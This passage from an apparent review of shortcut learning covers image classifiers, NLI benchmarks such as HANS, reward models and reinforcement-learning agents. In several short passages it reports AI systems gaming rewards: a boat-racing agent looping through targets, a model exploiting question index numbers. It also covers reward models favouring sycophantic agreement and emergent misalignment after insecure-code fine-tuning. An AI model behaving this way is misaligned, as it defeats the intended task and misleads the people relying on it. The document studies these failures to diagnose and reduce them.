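The researchers trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose settings without knowledge of the shift. The table shows accuracy in percent. The shifted figure is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, and accuracy on the worst region in later years for FMoW, a dataset of satellite images. "Class-balanced" means training or retraining on equal numbers from each class.

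| Dataset | ERM, ordinary | ERM, shifted | Class-balanced, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all five datasets, including against Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice. Its advantage was large on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, but only half a point over class balancing on CelebA. On CivilComments, the gain came with a loss of almost 11 points in ordinary accuracy. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds in earlier experiments, but it used group labels and a pretrained network.

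Li and colleagues tested several explanations. In the discriminative model for CivilComments, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, as gradient starvation predicts. In the generative model, majority and minority examples kept similar gradients throughout training. A generative model can always make a passage slightly more probable, so every example keeps contributing to the gradient.

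The generative classifier does better because it uses the label to predict the text, not simply because modelling the text produces better features. A control experiment moved the label marker to the end of the passage, so that the same network learned to predict the text without the label and then the label from the text. Worst-group accuracy was then 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a network trained only to predict the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier.

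Model size doesn't explain the result either. The three text models in that test were the same size, and larger discriminative image networks did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion models did use a pretrained component to compress the images. Replacing it with a simple compression learned from each dataset reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 61.7%, still nearly twice that of ERM, and raised accuracy at the new hospital to 93.8%.

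A linear version shows when the approach fails. Let the core feature be $y$ plus normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the shortcut be $B$ times the label in 90% of examples and $-B$ times the label in the rest. Linear discriminant analysis, an old generative classifier, models each class as a normal distribution. Within a class these features are independent, so each gets a weight proportional to its average for the positive class divided by its variance within a class. The typical contributions to the score are

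$$\text{core: }\frac{1}{\sigma^2},\qquad \text{shortcut: } B\cdot\frac{0.8B}{0.36B^2}\approx 2.2.$$

The shortcut's size $B$ cancels, so enlarging the shortcut does not increase its influence, as it would in a maximum-margin classifier. With $\sigma=0.15$, the core feature contributes 44 and easily outweighs the shortcut. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands.

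With $\sigma=0.6$ the core feature contributes only 2.8. Even with unlimited data, the generative classifier misclassifies 37% of the exceptions, compared with 16% for logistic regression. It overestimates the evidence from the shortcut because it models a two-valued feature as a bell curve. Logistic regression also does better in the simulations at this noise level, both on ordinary data and on exceptions. Generative classifiers therefore suit tasks where the core feature is consistent and the generative model describes the data well.

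They also require a lot of computation. Each image model has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, and takes about three days to train on one graphics card. Classifying a Waterbirds image takes 100 noise samples for each of two labels, or 200 passes through the network instead of one. FMoW has 62 classes, so an image there takes more than 6,000 passes. Li and colleagues call this amount of computation impractically high. Text needs only one pass per label.

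### Shape, texture and architecture

A network's architecture and training data also affect which features it uses, even without a special objective. The best-studied example is the preference for texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) proposed that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by their textures. Part of the evidence was that networks restricted to small patches can still classify ImageNet photographs well, so texture alone could be enough for that benchmark.

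In the same year, Baker, Lu and colleagues filled 40 object silhouettes, each with the texture of a different object (*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*). VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, gave the label that matched the shape for only five. On average, the correct shape label ranked 209th among the network's outputs. The network relied more on shape than texture for artefacts and rigid objects, but more on texture for animals.

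Texture can be a core feature. A gull's plumage identifies it on any background, so a classifier that ignored plumage would lose useful evidence. But a preference for texture causes errors when textures change and shapes don't, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches.

Measures of a model's preference for shape or texture can also mislead, because they don't show how well the model recognises either. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on objects with conflicting shape and texture. When only the outline indicated the shape, the networks chose the shape's label in 35% of trials and the texture's in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials when asked for the shape, and the texture in 56% when asked for the texture. The tests were not identical, but the networks' frequent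 failure to recognise either shape or texture seems to be a larger problem than their preference between them.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi et al., 2025) measures shape recognition on its own, using pairs of images that arrange the same local pieces into different objects. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects. A network limited to small patches scored at chance, which confirms that local texture is not enough. The best of the 86 models tested were transformers that learned without labels or from captions, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Models with higher scores also tended to rely less on backgrounds and resist noise better.

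The leading models also had different training objectives and far more data, so their results do not show that transformers are better because of their architecture. Architecture may make only a limited difference, since Shah and colleagues found the same simplicity bias in three kinds of network. Training can also change what an architecture does. Doshi and colleagues (2025) found that standard convolutional networks do not join separate edge fragments into contours as people do, but can learn to do so with fine-tuning.

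People remain better than networks at recognising global shape. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on fragmented line drawings of everyday objects from 12 categories. Most of the networks failed as soon as the outlines were fragmented.

Kato, He and colleagues made a similar comparison in the journal *iScience* in 2026, with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, describes the experiment. The researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in three ways that separate outline from detail:

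| Image | What remains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Black silhouette | Overall outline | Everything inside it |
| Isolated texture, such as fur | Surface pattern | Any outline |
| Many small copies of an object filling the picture | Details of the object | A single large outline |

No network matched the human pattern of recognition across all the conditions. When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently did worse than people. The experiments tested shape recognition in general and involved no spurious correlation, but the result suggests why networks can rely on a texture shortcut instead of shape.

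Some architectures have a built-in preference for simple evidence. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) created OccamNets, which by default use few layers and base each prediction on few locations in the image, but can use more of either when an example requires it. OccamNets matched or beat specialised training methods applied to standard architectures, and combining them with those methods improved results further.

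The compression argument suggests that this design should work on Waterbirds, where the bird covers fewer locations than the background, so a preference for few locations penalises the shortcut more. But a hospital's metal token in the corner of an X-ray is smaller than the signs of disease, so the same preference would favour the shortcut. A preference for few layers carries a similar risk when the spurious feature is a colour or fine texture, which early layers can detect.

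### Suppressing concepts in a trained model

If a finished network represents the shortcut separately from the core feature, it may be possible to remove the shortcut without retraining. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, do this using held-out images with ordinary class labels but no group labels:

1. For each class, take patches from the images that the network assigns to it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
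2. Approximate those activations as sums of about ten concept vectors, with no negative amounts.
3. For each misclassified image, shift the activations in the direction that would correct the prediction, and record which concepts appear or disappear.
4. Score each concept, and remove the high-scoring ones from the activations of new images.

If the network misses a waterbird, the bird's shape is still in the picture, so the missing feature is more likely to be the water. Correcting the prediction should then switch a "water" concept on. If the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the correction should switch that concept off. A concept's score is the average of how often corrections switch it on in the first case and off in the second. If corrections switch the water concept on for 70% of missed waterbirds and off for 60% of mistaken landbirds, the score is 0.65, above the researchers'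 threshold of 0.55.

Let $a$ be an image's activations, $u_k$ the amount of concept $k$ in them and $w_k$ its vector. The edited activations are

$$a' = a-\sum_{k\in B}u_k w_k,$$

where $B$ is the set of high-scoring concepts. The method then rescales $a'$ to the original length of $a$ and passes it to the unchanged last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, including a control that removed the same number of concepts at random.

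| Dataset | Original network | Identified concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |

On Waterbirds, the concepts were recognisable as vegetation and open water, and removing them also raised average accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. On CelebA, the concepts were only weakly related to gender, though some concerned hair length, lips or eye make-up, which partly indicate it. The random control also varied widely on CelebA, so the gain there is less certain.

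Removing spurious features lowered worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST. Vitry and colleagues suspect that this happened because the same directions encode both colour and digit shape. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that convolutional networks and vision transformers separate spurious features from others only partly, and to different degrees.

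Retraining works much better than concept suppression where it is possible. Last-layer retraining with group labels reached 92.9% on Waterbirds in the comparison that Vitry and colleagues cite, although with a larger network. Concept suppression also needs enough mistakes to analyse, and a held-out set with the same correlation as the training data may contain few. Researchers use related methods to remove concepts from language models.

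### Traces of the camera in pretrained encoders

Many image classifiers now start from a pretrained vision encoder, a large network that turns images into features for other tasks. Any shortcut in the encoder can pass to every model built on it. Ramos and colleagues found that encoders' features reveal how a photograph was taken and processed, including the camera model and the amount of JPEG compression. These traces are usually invisible to people.

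*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigates why image encoders learn to detect camera traces. People take and process different kinds of photograph differently. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. An encoder that learns from labels or captions can therefore use camera traces as clues to the content.

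In one experiment, ImageNet was recompressed with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. Each class was given its own combination, which was applied to a chosen share of its images, and the remaining images were given settings at random. As that share rose, networks trained on the images predicted the JPEG settings more accurately and classified the original test images less accurately. When the test images had the same link between class and compression, classification accuracy rose instead, so a test set held out from the recompressed images would have hidden the problem.

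The researchers also measured whether the traces interfered with recognition. They classified each test image by its most similar labelled images, first with the right class processed like the test image and the other classes processed differently, and then the other way round. An encoder unaffected by processing would score the same both times. The gap between the two scores grew with the strength of the correlation in training. Similarly, on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, camera settings interfered more with recognition in networks trained with stronger links between topic and camera settings.

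In a network trained on the original ImageNet, information about compression peaked in the middle layers and then declined, whereas in one trained with a strong correlation, it kept increasing towards the output.

Two remedies reduced the sensitivity. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey during training weakened both processing and camera traces. The second remedy added a linear layer to a finished encoder, trained to make JPEG settings hard to predict while keeping the features close to the originals. This also made the features less sensitive to other traces, including some from the camera. By contrast, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found that suppressing one shortcut increased reliance on another, so the outcome may depend on whether the shortcuts share low-level signals.

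The augmentations raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted ImageNet images, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The extra linear layer helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. It could also hurt the detection of AI-generated images, where low-level traces are part of the evidence. Networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at this task.

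## Shortcuts in language models, reward models and agents

Shortcuts occur in text as well as in images. The best-studied text shortcuts come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise guarantees that the hypothesis is true (entailment), contradicts it or does neither.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

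The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right just by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. The same rule gives the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this rule works in MNLI, the usual training set for the task. Where it applies, it gives the right answer for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for 261, an accuracy of 89%. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut based on negation.

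To expose the rule, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs from each. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise entails it in only half of the pairs. BERT, a pretrained language model they fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the three parts of HANS, it was right on 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs but only 4% to 16% of the others. It got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS and did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so their mistakes did not follow the shortcut.

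BERT's failures on HANS seem to come mostly from its training data. With 30,000 pairs built from the same templates added to that data, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. It did less well on templates left out of the added pairs. For instance, when the only passive premises in the added pairs were ones that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT got every example wrong in which a passive premise did entail it. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

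HANS may also overstate how much models depend on word overlap, because its sentences are unusual. He He's talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022) compares HANS with high-overlap pairs from MNLI. On pairs without entailment, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model of the same type, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. Some of the HANS errors may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar. But the MNLI pairs may be too easy, since many could contain the negation cue.

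### Later and current language models

Later models do better on HANS, but not all do well. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, 2024) prompted models without fine-tuning them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, 2026) fine-tuned two open models on a small part of MNLI. The figures below are accuracies in percent.

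| Model | Fine-tuned on MNLI | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | 84 | 97 | 12 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | No | 54 | 98 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | No | 86 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 92 | 100 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 93 | 99 | 45 |

The last two models beat GPT-4 on MNLI but do far worse on the HANS pairs without entailment. Fine-tuning may have taught them the shortcut, but they are also much smaller than GPT-4, and Gao and colleagues do not report their scores before fine-tuning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports a similar contrast. GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS without fine-tuning, while a fine-tuned BERT scored 84% and 52%.

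A model can score low without relying on overlap. When Yuan and colleagues put three MNLI examples in the prompt, Llama 2 Chat 70B's average accuracy fell from 43% to 3% on pairs without entailment and rose to almost 100% on entailed pairs. It was therefore answering "entailment" nearly every time, which could reflect a general preference for that answer.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, corrected for such preferences where they could. They deleted words from the test sentences and measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remained:

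$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{changed}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c},$$

where $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. With three labels, a model that scores 90% on the original sentences and has $R=70$ would still score 73% on the changed ones.

When every noun was deleted, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose items were written to fool strong models. The models may have memorised MNLI during pretraining, which could explain the difference. To rule this out, the researchers created 368 new test items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The ranges below cover all the models tested in each condition, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-4o.

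| Measure | MNLI-style items | Cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full sentences, % | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| Kept without nouns ($R$) | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Kept with only nouns and verbs ($R$) | 42–59 | 62–74 |

With the nouns deleted but words like "not" and "never" still in place, every model kept more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the other style. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes those words, and the advantage reversed. The models therefore still use these words as cues, but they can also work out the right answer without them. The difference between the two styles is more reliable than the exact scores, because language models wrote the new items and a single volunteer checked most of them.

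Language models can also use sentence structure as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, each with its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, answered 94% of questions correctly when they used their area's usual pattern, but 40% when they used another area's. It still scored 93% on questions that kept the usual pattern but had key words replaced with their opposites. This shows that large models can learn such a shortcut, although the training data linked pattern and subject unusually strongly.

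### Finding shortcuts and checking that a model uses them

A word can be correlated with a label in the data without a model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for both in text classifiers:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data keep the patterns that are reliably linked to a label.
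3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model makes small edits that remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut if these edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the linked label.

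On MNLI, the method reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns. It confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten are below. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average change after removal, points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
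| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. But the average change in that row is almost as large as for negation, a confirmed shortcut. The pattern also occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm it as a shortcut.

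The same lines of code can sort training examples into groups, replacing hand-made group labels. Using these groups with a reweighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, although results varied by several points between runs. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-made labels.

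The method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. When an example contains several confirmed or suspected patterns, the editing model removes them all at once, so the measured change can exaggerate the effect of any one pattern.

### Counterfactually augmented data

To make counterfactually augmented training data, people change as little of a text as possible so that its label flips. In a film review, for example, they might replace "fascinating" with "expected" and "captivating" with "mind-numbing", turning praise into criticism. The film's title and the rest of the review stay the same, so they no longer predict the label. A model trained on both versions is meant to rely on the edited words instead.

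A toy example from He's talk shows how this can go wrong. The original data are "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). The editors add "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". Each word's weight in a simple classifier is the share of positive sentences that contain it minus the share of negative sentences that contain it.

| Training data | book | movie | good | boring | fascinating | not |
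|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The edits remove the false clues "book" and "movie", as intended. They also reduce the weight of "good", a useful word, to zero, because the editor reversed that sentence's meaning by adding "not" and left "good" in both versions. In experiments by Joshi and He, using more varied kinds of edits improved accuracy on a new dataset, whereas adding more edited examples soon stopped helping.

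Edits can also strengthen an existing correlation. Editors can often create a contradiction most easily by inserting "not", and an entailment by reusing the premise's words. In one inference dataset, contradictions made up 52% of the original examples with a negation word and 66% of the edited ones. Among pairs with more than 90% word overlap, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%. As with Li and Evtimov's car images, suppressing some shortcuts strengthened others. Editors therefore need to know which cues they might introduce, even though the method was meant to remove the need to list spurious features.

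### Reward models

Companies often train chat models with a reward model, which is a network that scores responses. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, along with a record of which one people preferred. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the two scores, the usual model of the preference is

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, but the formula does not include the reasons for those choices. If people prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs, a reward model whose only input was length would score the longer one $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ higher. A real reward model also takes the content as input, but accuracy is harder to judge than length, so length can get much of the weight, as in the earlier linear example with a noisy core measurement. The chat model learns to produce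 responses that score well, so it may start to write longer responses that are no better.

Agreement with the user can also act as a shortcut. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user over a correct one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal et al., 2023) found that training language models with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement obtained with ordinary reward models.

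Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such cues in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected response in the subset on staying on topic. The main cue in the factual accuracy subset was the use of headings, and in the safety subset it was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. These are correlations in the data, and the researchers did not test whether any reward model relied on them. Some of the cues may not be spurious, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

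A reward model can learn which differences between answers matter from pairs that vary in controlled ways. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method for this called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to a question should have, such as accuracy, and then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. Crome trains the reward model to prefer the better version in each pair, and to treat pairs that differ mainly in other ways as ties.

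The ties directly weaken a shortcut such as length. If the example above had as many ties as ordinary pairs, the longer response would win 60% of the time overall, and the score gap based on length alone would fall from 0.85 to 0.41. Ties do not weaken a feature that is the same in both responses. Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by up to 5.4%, but this is a measure of overall quality and does not show how much reliance on any particular cue fell. Like counterfactual editing, the method also depends on the rewriting model changing only what it should.

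### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn a shortcut instead of the intended goal. In CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same behaviour and reward.

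In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated the two goals by training agents on the usual levels and testing them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that fell into a pit would instead show an ordinary failure of ability.

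When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a larger share of the training levels, the agents ran past it less often. The random-coin levels act like the waterbirds on land, because only they distinguish the two goals. Suppose an agent that always goes right happens to touch a randomly placed coin half the time. If 2% of the training levels have random coins, it still earns 99% of the reward available to an equally skilled agent that seeks the coin. With 10%, it earns 95%. The incentive to learn the right goal is therefore small when few levels have random coins.

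CoinRun's reward is correct because it is always given for collecting the coin and never for reaching the end. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from exploiting a faulty reward. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016, the score came from hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle through the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. That agent scored well on its reward, so the designers had to fix the reward. The CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin moves, and the remedy is more varied training levels.

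Language models trained by reinforcement learning can fail in the same way as the CoinRun agent. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes mathematics training in which each question's index number was its correct answer. The reward accurately reflected whether each answer was correct, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct earned steadily more of it as it learned to use the index number. The model failed when the number was missing or misleading.

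Scoring only final answers can be a faulty measure of sound reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that science benchmarks had marked correct. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of them came from methods such as guessing or trying out numbers, without a valid derivation. The share was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose, since a numerical search can be a good way to find a number.

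### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

When the training data fit several rules, a developer can sometimes describe the right one in words. Gao and colleagues built a small arithmetic task to test this. Every training example has the form $(y-2,\ y+2)\to y$, so the model can get $y$ by either adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second. For the new input (17, 5), the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

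Their method, contrastive prior steering, adds two terms to the ordinary loss $L_0$:

$$L = L_0+\lambda\,(L_+-\gamma L_-).$$

$L_+$ is the loss when the prompt also contains a correct hint, such as "use the first number", and $L_-$ is the loss when the hint is misleading. Training lowers $L_+$ and raises $L_-$, so the model learns to link the right answers with the intended rule. The test prompts contain no hints. Llama 3.1 8B followed the first-number rule in 65.3% of tests after ordinary fine-tuning and in 96.3% with the new method. When the second-number rule was intended, the figures were 34.7% and 100%. Including the correct hint in the training prompts, without the new method, gave 54.2% for the first-number rule and 51.6% for the second-number rule.

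The gains were smaller on more natural tasks. On HANS pairs without entailment, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen. In a medical task, the training prompts often included a suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. When the suggestions were misleading at test time, accuracy was 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.2% with the new method.

Concept ablation fine-tuning acts on the model's activations instead of its prompts. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They look for directions in the activations that correspond to an unwanted concept and remove them throughout fine-tuning. For an activation vector $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the edited activation is

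$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If a later layer computes $w\cdot h'$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is proportional to $h'$, which has no component along $v$. Fine-tuning therefore cannot make this layer respond more strongly to the concept. The model has to fit the unchanged training data in some other way.

Concept ablation was tested on three tasks. The best known is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation made such answers about ten times rarer without reducing performance on the fine-tuning task. The other two were multiple-choice tasks with a spurious correlation in the training data, which in one task involved gender.

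The method works only if someone recognises the unwanted concept. Candidate directions come from standard tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler components. A person or another model then has to inspect the text that activates each direction and decide which directions to remove. If the concept is missing from the candidates, or nobody realises that it will cause trouble, the model can still use it during fine-tuning.

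Removing a direction from a model's representation can also destroy useful information. In He's experiments, projecting out word overlap could remove information the model needed to judge entailment, because overlap is partly relevant to the answer. Vitry and colleagues had a similar problem with Colored MNIST.
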